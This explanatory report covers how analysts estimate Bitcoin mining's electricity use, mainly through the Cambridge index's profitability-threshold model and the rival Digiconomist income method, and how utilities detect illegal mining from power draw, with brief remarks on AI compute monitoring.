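# Estimating cryptocurrency mining from electricity use, detecting illegal mining by its power draw, and what both teach about AI compute

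## Why mining shows up in electricity use

Cryptocurrency mining is the use of computers to earn units of a digital currency. The largest such currency, Bitcoin, began operating in 2009, and its miners now fill warehouses with machines that repeat one kind of calculation day and night. Each calculation uses a little electricity, so energy analysts can estimate the whole network's electricity use from the number of calculations, which anyone can work out from public data. Utilities and police use metered electricity to look for people who mine without permission or on stolen power. Both methods interest researchers who study AI, because training a large AI model also takes a great deal of computation and electricity.

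### What miners compute

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its ledger of who owns what, so thousands of computers each keep a copy and need a way to agree on which transactions come next. One vote per computer would fail, because a cheat could easily register any number of fake computers. *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues, 2021) explains that an open network has to tie the weight of a vote to something scarce. Bitcoin ties it to computing work, and therefore to energy, which is why the method is called "proof of work".

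The work consists of computing hashes. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives an example using SHA-256, Bitcoin's hash function, in which "ccaf" produces a hash that begins 50896e72 and "CCAF" produces one that begins 17c791bb. Nobody knows how to run the function backwards or predict which input will give a hash with a particular property, so the only known way to find one is to keep trying inputs.

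A miner bundles recent transactions into a block, attaches an arbitrary number (the "nonce") and computes the hash. If the hash, read as a number, falls below a target set by the Bitcoin software, the miner may add the block to the ledger and collect a reward. Otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Other computers can check a winning nonce almost instantly, but finding one took about 480 sextillion tries (4.8 × 10²³) on average in early 2025. The network was then computing close to 800 quintillion hashes per second and finding a block about every ten minutes.

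People mine bitcoin to earn the block reward. The miner who finds a block currently receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees that users attach to their transactions. At 144 blocks a day, miners earn 450 new bitcoin daily. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives a price of about $71,000 per bitcoin for 5 March 2026. At that price, miners were competing for roughly $32 million a day in new bitcoin, and each could expect a share proportional to the hashes they computed.

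Adding machines doesn't increase the total reward that miners share. Every 2,016 blocks (about two weeks), the software resets the target so that blocks keep arriving ten minutes apart on average. If all miners double their machines, they find the same number of blocks and each hash earns half as much. More efficient machines don't reduce total electricity use in the long run. Sedlmeir and colleagues point out that as long as mining is profitable, miners will switch to better hardware and keep adding more until costs catch up with income. Later data are consistent with this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that the average machine became 24% more efficient in the year to June 2024, while the network's electricity use rose 17%, to 138 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), in the trade publication The Energy Mag, reports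 a preliminary Cambridge figure of about 190 TWh a year for December 2025.

Some cryptocurrencies don't need this race. In September 2022 Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced proof of work with a system in which participants put up their own coins as a stake. Its developers expected the change to cut energy use by 99.5%. Bitcoin dominates the mining that remains, and the firms in the Cambridge survey devoted 98% of their power capacity to it. Most research on mining and electricity therefore concerns Bitcoin.

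### One machine on the meter

Hashrate is the number of hashes that a machine, or the whole network, computes per second. Terahashes per second (TH/s, trillions of hashes per second) suit a single machine, and exahashes per second (EH/s, a million times larger) suit the network. The Congressional Research Service puts the Bitcoin network's hashrate at about 26 EH/s in March 2018 and between 840 and 1,600 EH/s, depending on the day, in March 2026.

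In 2009 people mined Bitcoin on laptops. They moved on to graphics cards, then to programmable chips and, from 2013, to ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips built for a single task, here computing Bitcoin's hashes. The Congressional Research Service cites a comparison between the Antminer S9, an older ASIC machine, and PlayStation 3 consoles. One S9 computes 14 trillion hashes per second (TH/s) on 1,372 watts. Matching that would take more than half a million consoles and 40 megawatts, nearly 30,000 times the power. Anyone who mines Bitcoin for profit therefore uses ASICs.

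A newer machine serves better as a yardstick. Bitmain's *S21, Specifications* lists a box 40 centimetres long that computes 200 TH/s and draws 3,500 watts, or 3.5 kilowatts (kW), at the wall. That is its power: the rate at which it uses electricity at any moment. Energy is power multiplied by time, and energy is what appears on a bill. An average month has 730 hours, so a machine that never stops uses

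3.5 kW × 730 hours ≈ 2,550 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

Sedlmeir and colleagues equate 60 TWh a year with the consumption of 15 million households, which works out to 4,000 kWh per household. One S21 uses that much in under seven weeks.

Dividing a machine's power by its hashrate gives its energy per hash, in joules per terahash (J/TH). A watt is one joule per second, so the S21 uses 3,500 W ÷ 200 TH/s = 17.5 J/TH, compared with 98 J/TH for the old S9.

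The machine's earnings depend on the going rate per hash. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put that rate at $54.30 a day per 1,000 TH/s at the end of 2024. An S21 has a fifth of that hashrate, so it earned $10.86 a day and used 84 kWh. Its owner broke even at an electricity price of about 13 cents per kWh. The break-even price drops to between 5 and 9 cents on the March 2026 price and hashrates given above, leaving out fees. Many ordinary customers pay more than that for electricity and would lose money running a miner on their household tariff.

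Professional miners pay much less. The median firm in the survey reported paying $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity, or 4.5 cents per kWh. With other cash operating expenses included, the median was $55.50, so electricity made up 81.1% of the total. That percentage is a ratio of two medians, is based on 32 firms, and leaves out non-cash costs such as the falling value of the machines. Electricity is therefore most of the cost of running a machine once someone has bought it, but not necessarily most of the total cost of mining.

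It still explains much of miners' behaviour. A bitcoin sells for the same price whoever mined it, so miners compete mainly by finding cheaper power. At the end of 2024, a 45 J/TH machine still made money at $40 per megawatt-hour, while a much more efficient 30 J/TH machine lost money at $80. The S9 needed power below about $23, close to the cheapest rate any surveyed firm reported. Stealing electricity is attractive because any working machine covers its running costs when power is free.

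A single S21 on an 800 EH/s network would find a block once every 76 years on average. Miners therefore join pools, which combine the hashrate of many machines and share the rewards. Four pools controlled more than 75% of the network's hashrate in the second half of 2024. Each miner sends its pool hashes that meet an easier target than the network's as evidence of work done, and the pool pays accordingly. Someone with two machines in a garage can thus earn a small, steady income, and loses some of it every hour the machines are off.

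Load factor is average power divided by peak power over a period. It is close to 1 for a mining machine that runs steadily without stopping. A workshop that also uses 2,550 kWh in a month, but only during 22 eight-hour days, draws about 14.5 kW while it is open and almost nothing otherwise, so its load factor is about 0.24. Hourly readings would easily distinguish the two, even though their monthly electricity use is the same.

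Large legal mines draw power less steadily than this. Operators in Texas switch off to avoid peak charges, and are sometimes paid to do so. The firms in the Cambridge survey cut their consumption by 888 gigawatt-hours this way in 2023. US government statisticians assumed that American mines ran at 80% of capacity when estimating their electricity use. A perfectly flat load is probably more typical of a small miner without a contract that rewards switching off.

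Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Ten S21s draw 35 kW. At a site with a PUE of 1.1, fans and other equipment raise the total to 38.5 kW. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US Department of Energy analysis of mining assumed PUE values of 1.1 and 1.2.

### From hashes to power, and back

These quantities fit into one formula:

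power = hashrate × energy per hash × PUE

Nobody meters the whole Bitcoin network, so researchers estimate its electricity use from its hashrate, which can be calculated from public data. According to Sedlmeir and colleagues, a random hash had a 1 in 6 × 10²² chance of winning a block in early 2020. Miners won a block about every 600 seconds, so they must have been computing around 10²⁰ hashes per second, or 100 EH/s.

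In their Cambridge survey, Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues estimated that the surveyed firms had 268 EH/s in mid-2024, or 48% of the network, which implies a total of about 558 EH/s. Multiplying that total by their average of 28.2 J/TH gives 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 138 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year, which matches the published estimate. Cooling adds to this wherever the J/TH figure covers only the machines.

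The hashrate in this calculation is more certain than the energy per hash. The same network would have drawn 9.8 GW if every hash had come from an S21, and about 55 GW if every hash had come from an S9. Few miners had electricity cheap enough to run an S9 profitably, which rules out the second case but still leaves a wide range. The best-known running estimate, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, is largely a method for choosing a value for the energy per hash.

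A utility that suspects a building of mining has the opposite problem, because it knows the power draw and must work out what is using it. A constant reading of 35 kW could come from ten S21s, or from about 25 S9s with less than a fifth of the hashrate. A cold store or an office server room might draw a similar amount without computing any Bitcoin hashes. The utility can estimate hashrate by dividing the power by PUE and by energy per hash, but only once someone has established that the load is mining. Analysts of the whole network don't have to establish this, because each new block is itself evidence that miners did the work. Their errors make a national or global total too high or too low, while a utility's error can send inspectors to a business that isn't mining. Outsiders studying large AI sites face the same problem as the utility, since they can often see how much power a site draws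 but not what it computes.

Governments want the network-wide estimate mostly for energy statistics. People have told the U.S. Energy Information Administration that they worry about mining straining the grid at peak hours, raising electricity prices and increasing carbon dioxide emissions. Asking miners how much electricity they use would be better than inferring it, but American statisticians still have to infer it. The agency began a survey in January 2024 under an emergency clearance, but had withdrawn it by 1 March in negotiations with mining companies that had gone to court over it. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of April 2026, the agency had not tried to survey miners again, although it had begun voluntary pilot studies of data centres.

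Detection at the level of a building matters most where electricity is cheap or scarce. Miners arrived in New York State in 2017 looking for hydroelectric power, and in 2018 the state's regulator allowed municipal utilities to charge a separate tariff to customers with very dense loads. A utility can only apply such a tariff if it knows which customers are mining. Detection matters more where a government subsidises household electricity, because a miner paying the household rate turns the subsidy into private income. Miners who steal electricity shift its cost to the utility and its other customers. Blackouts are another concern. Iran and Kazakhstan restricted mining because they were worried about the reliability of supply, and even a dozen S21 mining machines add a constant 42 kW to a local network that may have been sized for homes. The newest reason for detection comes from AI governance,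 where some proposals would treat heavy electricity use as a sign that someone is training a large model.

### Banned, unlicensed or stolen

People use "illegal mining" for three different situations, and the evidence needed in each is different.

Some governments ban mining outright. China banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and many miners left, but some reportedly carried on in secret, and China still had 21% of mining that December, according to the Cambridge index. Under a ban, showing that someone is mining is enough to prove the offence. The miner may well have an accurate meter and pay every bill, in which case the utility's records already include the load.

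Elsewhere mining is legal but requires a permit, a registration or a special tariff, and the offence is skipping that step. Identical machines next door may be lawful. An inspector can use electricity readings to decide where to look, but must then check the address against the list of licence holders to identify an offence.

The third situation is legal mining on stolen power. The crime is stealing the electricity, whatever it is used for. This is the hardest of the three to see in billing data, because a miner who bypasses the meter can have a modest bill. The utility has to measure further up the line, for example at the transformer that serves the street, and compare the result with the total from the customers' meters.

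One site can belong to two of these groups. A person who mines under a ban has an extra reason to bypass the meter, since an accurate reading would be evidence against them. Official counts of "illegal miners" often combine the offences, so a difference between two countries' counts may reflect different laws as much as different amounts of mining.

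## From hashrate to gigawatts: the Cambridge index

The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index is a daily estimate of how much power the Bitcoin network draws. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched it in July 2019. According to the centre's *About CBECI*, Michel Rauchs, Anton Dek and Apolline Blandin created the original design, and Alexander Neumueller has led the project since November 2021. The design adapts an earlier method by the analyst Marc Bevand. It starts from the network's total hashrate and a list of real mining machines, then identifies which machines could be earning more than their electricity costs.

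The index reports power in gigawatts and the energy that power would use over a year in terawatt-hours. It gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess for each. All three use the same hashrate and differ only in the assumed machines and PUE.

### Hashrate from difficulty

Bitcoin's software expresses its target as a number called the difficulty. At a difficulty of 1, which corresponds to the easiest target the software allows, about one hash in 2³² (4.3 billion) wins a block. At a difficulty of D the target is D times smaller, so miners need D × 2³² hashes on average. If they find a block every 600 seconds, their hashrate must be

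H = D × 2³² ÷ 600.

*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) uses this formula to calculate what ordinary miners consume before comparing them with hypothetical quantum ones. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion for 27 November 2026. Multiplying this by 2³² and dividing by 600 gives 1.0386 × 10²¹ hashes per second, or 1,038.6 EH/s.

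The 600 seconds is the target interval between blocks, but the actual interval varies. In the two weeks before that date, the difficulty was 134.82 trillion, so the formula gives 965 EH/s. Blocks were arriving every 558 seconds, however, which puts the hashrate at about 1,038 EH/s. The software then raised the difficulty by 7.61% to match. Using 600 seconds in the formula therefore gives the average hashrate of the previous two weeks, while calculating today's hashrate requires the actual block times.

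The index uses a daily average, which is noisy because miners find blocks at random. Miners expect 144 blocks a day, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 12, or 8%. Cambridge applies a seven-day moving average to the annualised figure, which reduces this error to about 3%. The website updated its power estimate every 30 seconds until May 2021, when Cambridge switched to daily updates because the real-time hashrate data were unreliable.

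### The profitability threshold

Energy per hash is the harder input to estimate, because nobody knows how many of each machine are running. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* describes a public list of more than 100 ASIC models released since 2013. Experts helped the centre adjust the manufacturers' figures towards what the machines use in practice. For hardware released since mid-2014, the model only includes machines from Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, which have an estimated 85% or more of the market.

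Cambridge then assumes that miners only run a machine if its income at least covers its electricity. Call the daily value of new bitcoin B, the daily fees F, the hashrate in terahashes per second H, and the price of one joule of electricity P. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the network computes 86,400 × H terahashes daily and each one earns (B + F) ÷ (86,400 × H). A machine with an energy per hash of η joules per terahash spends P × η on computing it. Setting cost equal to income gives the highest energy per hash that still pays, which is the profitability threshold:

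θ = (B + F) ÷ (86,400 × H × P).

For example, on a network of 1,000 EH/s (10⁹ TH/s) with bitcoin at $80,000, miners earn 450 new bitcoin a day, worth $36 million, ignoring fees. They compute 8.64 × 10¹³ terahashes a day, so each terahash earns about $4.17 × 10⁻⁷. Cambridge assumes electricity costs $0.05 per kWh, or about $1.39 × 10⁻⁸ per joule, since a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Dividing the revenue per terahash by the cost per joule gives a profitability threshold of 30 J/TH. An S21, at 17.5 J/TH, is comfortably profitable, while an S9, at 98 J/TH, is far from profitable.

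A quicker calculation gives the same answer. At five cents per kWh, $36 million buys 720 million kWh, or 30 GW for a day. Dividing 30 GW by 10⁹ TH/s gives 30 J/TH. The threshold is therefore the energy per hash at which miners would spend their entire income on electricity.

Cambridge applies the five-cent price everywhere and in every year. It chose that price after talking to miners around the world. The price is close to the 4.5-cent median in Cambridge's later survey, so it looks reasonable as a middle value for established companies. It is less representative of people mining in a garage or of countries with unusual tariffs.

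The threshold moves quickly, unlike the assumed electricity price. A set of machines computing 1,000 TH/s at 1 J/TH draws one kilowatt and costs $1.20 a day to run at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the daily income per 1,000 TH/s by 1.2 therefore gives the threshold in J/TH. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck, puts that income at $40.24 on 1 October 2026, for a threshold of 33.5 J/TH. On 27 November bitcoin was at $59,864 and fees were adding 0.61% to the value of the new coins. Together with the new difficulty, these figures give an income of $26.10 and a threshold of 21.7 J/TH. Dallaire-Demers lists Bitmain's S19, the generation before the S21, at about 29.5 J/TH, so under the model it was worth running in early October but would have run at a loss eight weeks later.

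Owners don't usually unplug their machines after one bad day, so Cambridge uses a 14-day moving average of the threshold. If no machine on the list is profitable, the model assumes that the last profitable set is still powering the network. The model also requires a bitcoin price, so the estimates begin on 18 July 2010, the first date with one available. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculates that all mining before then used 4.74 megawatt-hours, about what a single S21 uses in eight weeks.

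### A floor, a ceiling and a best guess

For the lower bound, Cambridge assumes that every miner runs the most efficient machine available and that cooling and other overheads add only 1%, a PUE of 1.01. If that machine were the S21, the example network would draw

10⁹ TH/s × 17.5 J/TH × 1.01 ≈ 17.7 GW,

or 155 TWh a year. The S21 no longer sets the standard. CoinShares, an investment firm that follows the listed miners, describes newer 3-nanometre chips from Block's Proto division as the most efficient mining hardware ever made, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout As CORZ, KEEL, IREN, CIFR Get Ready*. The floor in this example falls by about 1 GW for each joule per terahash that a new machine saves. A machine that used 10 J/TH would lower it to 10.1 GW.

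The upper bound is the power the network would draw if every miner ran the least efficient machine that still makes money, at a site with a PUE of 1.20. If the list contains a machine at the 30 J/TH threshold, the machines would draw 30 GW and the sites 36 GW in total, or about 315 TWh a year.

Apart from gaps in the list of machines, the ceiling depends on miners' income and the price of electricity, not on the hashrate. If the hashrate doubles while the bitcoin price stays the same, each hash earns half as much, so the threshold falls to 15 J/TH and the ceiling is still 36 GW. The ceiling is also slightly too high by its own assumptions, because the threshold leaves out the cost of cooling. Miners drawing 36 GW would pay $43.2 million a day for electricity and earn $36 million.

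Cambridge treats both bounds as hypothetical extremes. New machines take months to arrive and are sometimes in short supply, so miners can't all have the most efficient one. Operators with limited space have good reason to use efficient machines, so they won't all choose the least efficient one. The range between the bounds isn't a statistical margin of error, because it comes with no probabilities for where the true figure lies within it.

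The best guess assumes a PUE of 1.10 and a mixture of all the profitable machines, weighted toward newer models. Cambridge adds two months to each model's release date to allow for delivery and installation. The model has a weight of 1 for the first year after that, then loses 0.2 each year until it reaches zero after five years. Cambridge divides each model's weight by the sum of all the weights to get its share of the network's hashrate.

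The following table applies these weights to five invented machines, all of them under the 30 J/TH threshold.

| Time since deployment | Energy per hash | Weight | Share of hashrate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1 year | 16 J/TH | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| 1 to 2 years | 19 J/TH | 0.8 | 26.7% |
| 2 to 3 years | 22 J/TH | 0.6 | 20.0% |
| 3 to 4 years | 25 J/TH | 0.4 | 13.3% |
| 4 to 5 years | 28 J/TH | 0.2 | 6.7% |

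Multiplying each energy per hash by its share and adding the results gives a fleet average of 20 J/TH. The best guess for the example network is therefore

10⁹ TH/s × 20 J/TH × 1.10 = 22 GW,

or about 193 TWh a year.

If the bitcoin price falls far enough to lower the threshold to 24 J/TH, the two oldest machines drop out, the other three take over their share, and the average falls to 18.5 J/TH. The estimate drops from 22 GW to about 20.4 GW with no change in the hashrate. Something similar happened to the real index in 2022. In September of that year, Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (2022) put Bitcoin's annual greenhouse gas emissions 14.1% below the 2021 level, explaining that lower profitability had reduced electricity use even though the hashrate had grown substantially. The fall in electricity use came from a model based on the bitcoin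 price, not from metering, though the explanation may well be right, since miners do switch off unprofitable machines.

### What the 2023 revision corrected

Cambridge has changed the best guess several times. The first version gave every profitable model an equal share of the hashrate. In July 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log*, the centre added estimates of how many Antminer S7 and S9 machines were running, which the data firm Coin Metrics had derived from patterns in miners' nonces. Cambridge removed these estimates in May 2022 because it concluded that they probably overstated the number of old machines. In the same update, it limited the basket to models less than five years old. It introduced the age-based weights on 31 August 2023.

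Giving each machine model an equal share of the hashrate became a problem because new machines were so much more powerful. In Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*, Neumueller gave the example of the Antminer S5, a 2014 machine that computes 1.155 TH/s. He thought mining was so lucrative in 2021 that even an S5 could make a profit. Giving the S5 the same share of the hashrate as a new 100 TH/s machine implies that 87 S5s are running for each new machine. The five-year limit had already excluded the S5 by the 2023 revision, but machines three or four years old still counted for as much as new ones.

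This was especially unrealistic in 2021. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains that China's ban left miners short of places to plug in their equipment, so even new machines sat in warehouses. An operator with new machines in storage would be unlikely to use the limited space for old ones.

To see which machines accounted for the growth in hashrate, Neumueller used sales figures from Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. The table compares the age of the hashrate Canaan had sold since 2017 with the ages that the old and new versions of the model assumed for the end of 2021.

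| Age of machine | Canaan's sales | Old model | Revised model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1 year | 44.8% | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| 1 to 2 years | 12.4% | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| 2 to 3 years | 19.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.8% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 to 5 years | about 5% | 13.5% | about 5% |

The revised model matches Canaan's figures well for machines more than three years old. For the newest machines, it is closer than before but still assumes less than half of Canaan's share. Neumueller chose to be cautious. Canaan accounted for only 17% to 18% of worldwide sales, and its 2020 models had sold poorly, which distorts the second row. A machine sold in December may also not have been running by the end of the month. But the comparison treats everything Canaan had sold since 2017 as still in use, which exaggerates the share of old machines. The evidence supports the revision, though the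 index may still overestimate electricity use in very profitable years.

A second check used American import records. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the network grew by about 131 EH/s. Neumueller converted the weight of imported mining equipment into hashrate using the specifications of Canaan's machines, and got about 56 EH/s for the United States. Scaled up by the country's share of world mining, that came to 147 EH/s. New machines could therefore account for all of the growth, even if no old ones came out of storage. The result depends heavily on the conversion from kilograms, and some of the later imports were probably not yet running.

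Cambridge also applied the new weights to past years. Its estimate fell from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh for 2021 and from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh for 2022. Estimates for years before 2021 hardly changed, because machines were improving so fast then that old ones soon became unprofitable and left the basket anyway. The estimated average energy per hash for 2021 fell from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH, a drop of 14%, and the electricity estimate fell by the same proportion because the number of hashes was unchanged.

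A 14% correction matters to the analysts and researchers who build on the index. According to Blockworks, JPMorgan responded to the revision by cutting its estimate of the cost of producing a bitcoin from $21,000 to $18,000. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) adapted the index's model to estimate how bans in one country change emissions elsewhere.

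The new version still responds strongly to profitability. It estimates that the average machine's energy use rose from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to nearly 70 J/TH in February 2021, or about 40% in four months. The old version had it reaching almost 80 J/TH. Either increase would require miners to bring back a great many old machines within one winter, but Neumueller's own evidence suggests that growth came mainly from new ones.

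### When electricity is nearly free

The threshold is inversely proportional to the electricity price. In the example, a miner paying four cents per kWh can use machines of up to 37.5 J/TH, and one paying six cents has to stay below 25 J/TH. Visitors to the Cambridge website can change the assumed price. A lower price raises the upper bound and can raise the best guess, since it lets less efficient machines into the basket.

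At one cent per kWh the threshold is 150 J/TH, and an S9 becomes profitable again. Each TH/s earns 3.6 cents a day in the example, so an S9 computing 14 TH/s earns about 50 cents. It uses 33 kWh a day, which costs $1.65 at five cents per kWh and 33 cents at one cent. The machine therefore loses over a dollar a day at the higher price but makes 17 cents at the lower one. A one-cent price would allow the whole network to run on S9s, which would raise the upper bound from 36 GW to 118 GW.

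When electricity costs nothing, the formula divides by zero and there is no profitability threshold. Someone with stolen power can therefore mine with the oldest and cheapest second-hand equipment. The whole model assumes that profitability limits which machines are running, which is not true for stolen power. Cambridge points out that if the upper bound allowed any device capable of hashing, including ordinary computer processors, the estimate would soon exceed the world's electricity generation.

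The error in the global total is probably small. The difficulty reflects every hash, including those computed on stolen power, so the hashrate is still right and only the energy per hash is wrong. Suppose that S9s running on free electricity supplied 1% of the example network's hashrate, which would take over 700,000 machines. The fleet average would be 20.8 J/TH instead of 20, and the best guess would be too low by about 0.9 GW, or 4%. The estimate for a country with heavy subsidies could be much further off. If all of its miners used S9s, they would draw almost five times as much power as the 20 J/TH average implies.

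Legal miners, like thieves, may pay almost nothing extra to mine for another hour. Asianet Newsable reports that Core Scientific, an American company converting its sites to AI, lost money on mining in the second quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of −56%. Its managers said they were running the remaining machines only to offset contractual power obligations. If a company has to pay for electricity whether it uses it or not, the five-cent threshold doesn't determine whether it keeps mining.

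Companies also switch off machines that the index's profitability threshold would count as running. CoinShares estimated that AI work earned about $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, compared with about $0.5 million for mining, so a miner with a good grid connection might switch to AI work even while its mining machines cover their costs. The index partly captures this loss because the hashrate falls, but the profitability rule doesn't identify which machines were switched off.

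### Remaining weaknesses and the latest reading

The Cambridge methodology acknowledges that the threshold leaves out maintenance and cooling costs, so inefficient machines can stay in the basket for too long. Replacing the example's five cents per kWh with the Cambridge survey's median cash operating cost of 5.55 cents would lower the threshold from 30 to 27 J/TH and remove the oldest machine in the table above.

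The weights are another weakness. Cambridge took them from the accounts of listed mining companies, which often write off a machine in equal steps over five years. Those schedules track the machine's book value, and it may run for more or less time than that. The weights also don't account for sales, so if a manufacturer releases a bestseller and a flop in the same month, both receive the same share of the hashrate. Differences in sales can be large. Canaan's 2019 series outsold its 2020 series even in 2020.

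Published specifications are uncertain as well. The S9 figures in this report come to 98 J/TH, while Dallaire-Demers gives about 80. Some of the gap may come from different versions of the machine, and owners can also change the energy per hash by running a machine faster or slower than the manufacturer intended. Manufacturers may mine with new models before selling them, and those machines would be missing from the list. Even models on open sale take time to appear, because Cambridge usually adds them in batches, such as nine in October 2024 and two in February 2025. Each delay makes the modelled fleet look less efficient than the real one.

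The most recent reading, about 151 TWh a year or 17.2 GW, comes from *Myth*, an undated page by the investment firm 21shares that cites the Cambridge index. CoinShares put the network at roughly 920 EH/s in mid-2026. If the reading dates from around then, a PUE of 1.10 implies a fleet average of 17 J/TH, slightly better than an S21. This is a big improvement on the 28.2 J/TH that Cambridge's survey found in mid-2024, but it is plausible, because two more years of improvement at the 24% a year that Cambridge reported would bring the average to about 16 J/TH.

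It is harder to reconcile with the preliminary Cambridge figure of about 190 TWh for December 2025, which is a quarter higher. *Bitcoin Kurs* reports that the hashrate in November 2026 was 8% below its level a year earlier, which would explain only part of the difference. Low prices in 2026 also lowered the threshold, to about 23 J/TH in June based on CoinShares' income figures, and a lower threshold removes older machines from the model. Miners may have unplugged all of those machines, but the index would show the same fall if they had kept some running.

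## Other ways to estimate the total, and why they disagree

Cambridge estimates which machines are running based on what they could earn. Other analysts have started from miners' income, patterns in the blocks, manufacturers' sales, or what miners report. Most of them multiply the same public hashrate by an energy per hash, so their estimates differ mainly because they assume different machines are running. The income method doesn't use the hashrate.

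### A share of miners' income

The best-known rival to the Cambridge index is Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, run by the Dutch economist Alex de Vries-Gao. He argues that estimates built from lists of machines come out too low, because they ignore unreliable machines, hot climates and cooling. He starts instead from the idea that miners' income limits how many machines they can afford to run. He assumes that a certain share of the income goes on electricity and divides by the price:

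electricity use = income × share spent on electricity ÷ electricity price.

In the earlier example network, miners' entire income would buy 30 GW of electricity. If they spend 60% of that income on electricity, the network draws 18 GW, compared with 22 GW from Cambridge's best-guess method.

De Vries-Gao estimated electricity use from the share of miners' income that goes to electricity. He used a share of 60% in 2017 and 2018, but it had fallen to 36.28% by April 2024. At that time he put miners' income at $23.1 billion a year, which meant they spent $8.4 billion on electricity and, at five cents per kWh, used 167.55 TWh.

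The share is closely related to Cambridge's profitability threshold, which is the energy per hash at which electricity would take all of the income. If both methods use the same electricity price, then

share = average energy per hash × PUE ÷ threshold.

For the example network, that share is 20 × 1.10 ÷ 30, or 73%. Assuming 60% instead therefore implies an average of 16.4 J/TH, which would mean that nearly every miner had a machine less than a year old. A share of 36.28% would give the example network 10.9 GW, far less than the 17.7 GW it would need if every machine were an S21. The share therefore has to change when income does. This doesn't show that De Vries-Gao's 2024 figure was wrong, because he applied the 36.28% share to a time when mining was more profitable.

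Miners' income can drop overnight, because about every four years the Bitcoin software halves the number of new coins in each block, most recently in April 2024. If the price and fees had stayed the same, that halving would have cut the $23.1 billion in income roughly in half. Cambridge's estimate for the end of June, 137.4 TWh, would cost $6.9 billion at five cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 60% of the remaining income. So the right share of income to assume for electricity could have risen from about 36% to 60% within a few months.

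Marc Bevand, whose method Cambridge adapted, criticises the income approach in *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, published on his blog under the name mrb. He recounts that de Vries-Gao first assumed miners spent 100% of their income on electricity, then 65%, then 60%. To justify the 65%, de Vries-Gao estimated that an Antminer S9 used $745 to $1,159 of electricity over its working life and cost $500 to produce, which makes electricity 60% to 70% of the total. Bevand objected that most miners have to pay the retail price, which ranged from about $1,060 to $2,320. At $2,000 a machine, electricity is only 27% to 37% of the total, and an even smaller share of income if the miner makes a profit.

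De Vries-Gao replied that electricity's share of mining income would eventually converge on 60%. That could be true in a settled market where competition has removed most of the profit, but the 2017 market was far from settled, and miners were spending heavily on new machines. Bevand calculated that electricity had cost between 6.3% and 38.6% of the lifetime income of each mining machine model released since late 2014. The 36% that de Vries-Gao used in 2024 is within that range, though the market had changed a lot by then.

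They also disagreed about what break-even means. In a 2017 comment under the article, de Vries-Gao wrote that a network breaking even as a whole could still include new machines that paid for themselves. The Antminer S7, which used about 250 J/TH, was the best machine on public sale when Bevand first wrote on the subject. De Vries-Gao added that it would have lost money from its first day if the network were as efficient as Bevand claimed. Bevand answered that more efficient chips were already running, and that a network that only covers its electricity never recovers the cost of its machines. Bevand's argument about machine costs is stronger, because nobody would buy a machine expecting to earn back only the cost of electricity.

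The income method has a second adjustable number, the period over which it averages the bitcoin price. Mines take months to build, so electricity use lags the price, and de Vries-Gao used an average to allow for this. According to Bevand, the period was 60 days in May 2017 and 439 days by March 2018. On 14 March 2018 the 60-day average was $10,300 and the 439-day average was $5,100, so the longer period roughly halved the estimate. De Vries-Gao told Bevand that he derived the period from the price's volatility, but Bevand couldn't reproduce the formula from his description.

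The index has also stayed flat while the network was changing. It showed 73.12 TWh every day from the end of July to mid-November 2018, and again from July 2019 until at least January 2020. After China's crackdown in 2021 caused the largest fall in hashrate on record, the mining executive Ben Gagnon pointed out that the index was still at its peak of 135.12 TWh. For that to be right, the machines still running would have had to use far more energy per hash than before. Gagnon's industry has an interest in lower estimates, but his arithmetic is correct. A long average can reasonably smooth out a price crash if miners keep running through it, but the fall in hashrate was direct evidence that they had switched machines off.

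### Patterns in the nonces

Each block contains its winning nonce, a number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. Every nonce is equally likely to win, so if machines tried them all equally often, the winning ones would be spread evenly over that range. Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues, in *Coin Metrics’ State of the Network*, report that the overwhelming majority of ASICs instead leave a recognisable pattern because of their chip design. An analyst who knows each model's pattern can infer the mix of machines from the published blocks.

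Suppose one model of mining machine never tries the lowest quarter of the nonces, and all the others try every nonce equally. If that model supplies a fifth of the hashrate, the lowest quarter will contain 20% of the winning nonces instead of 25%. Miners find about 4,320 blocks a month, so chance typically moves the observed 20% by about 0.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate of the model's share off by about 2.4 points. That is accurate enough for a model with a fifth of the network but useless for one with 1%. Combining more months reduces the error, but the mix of machines changes in the meantime.

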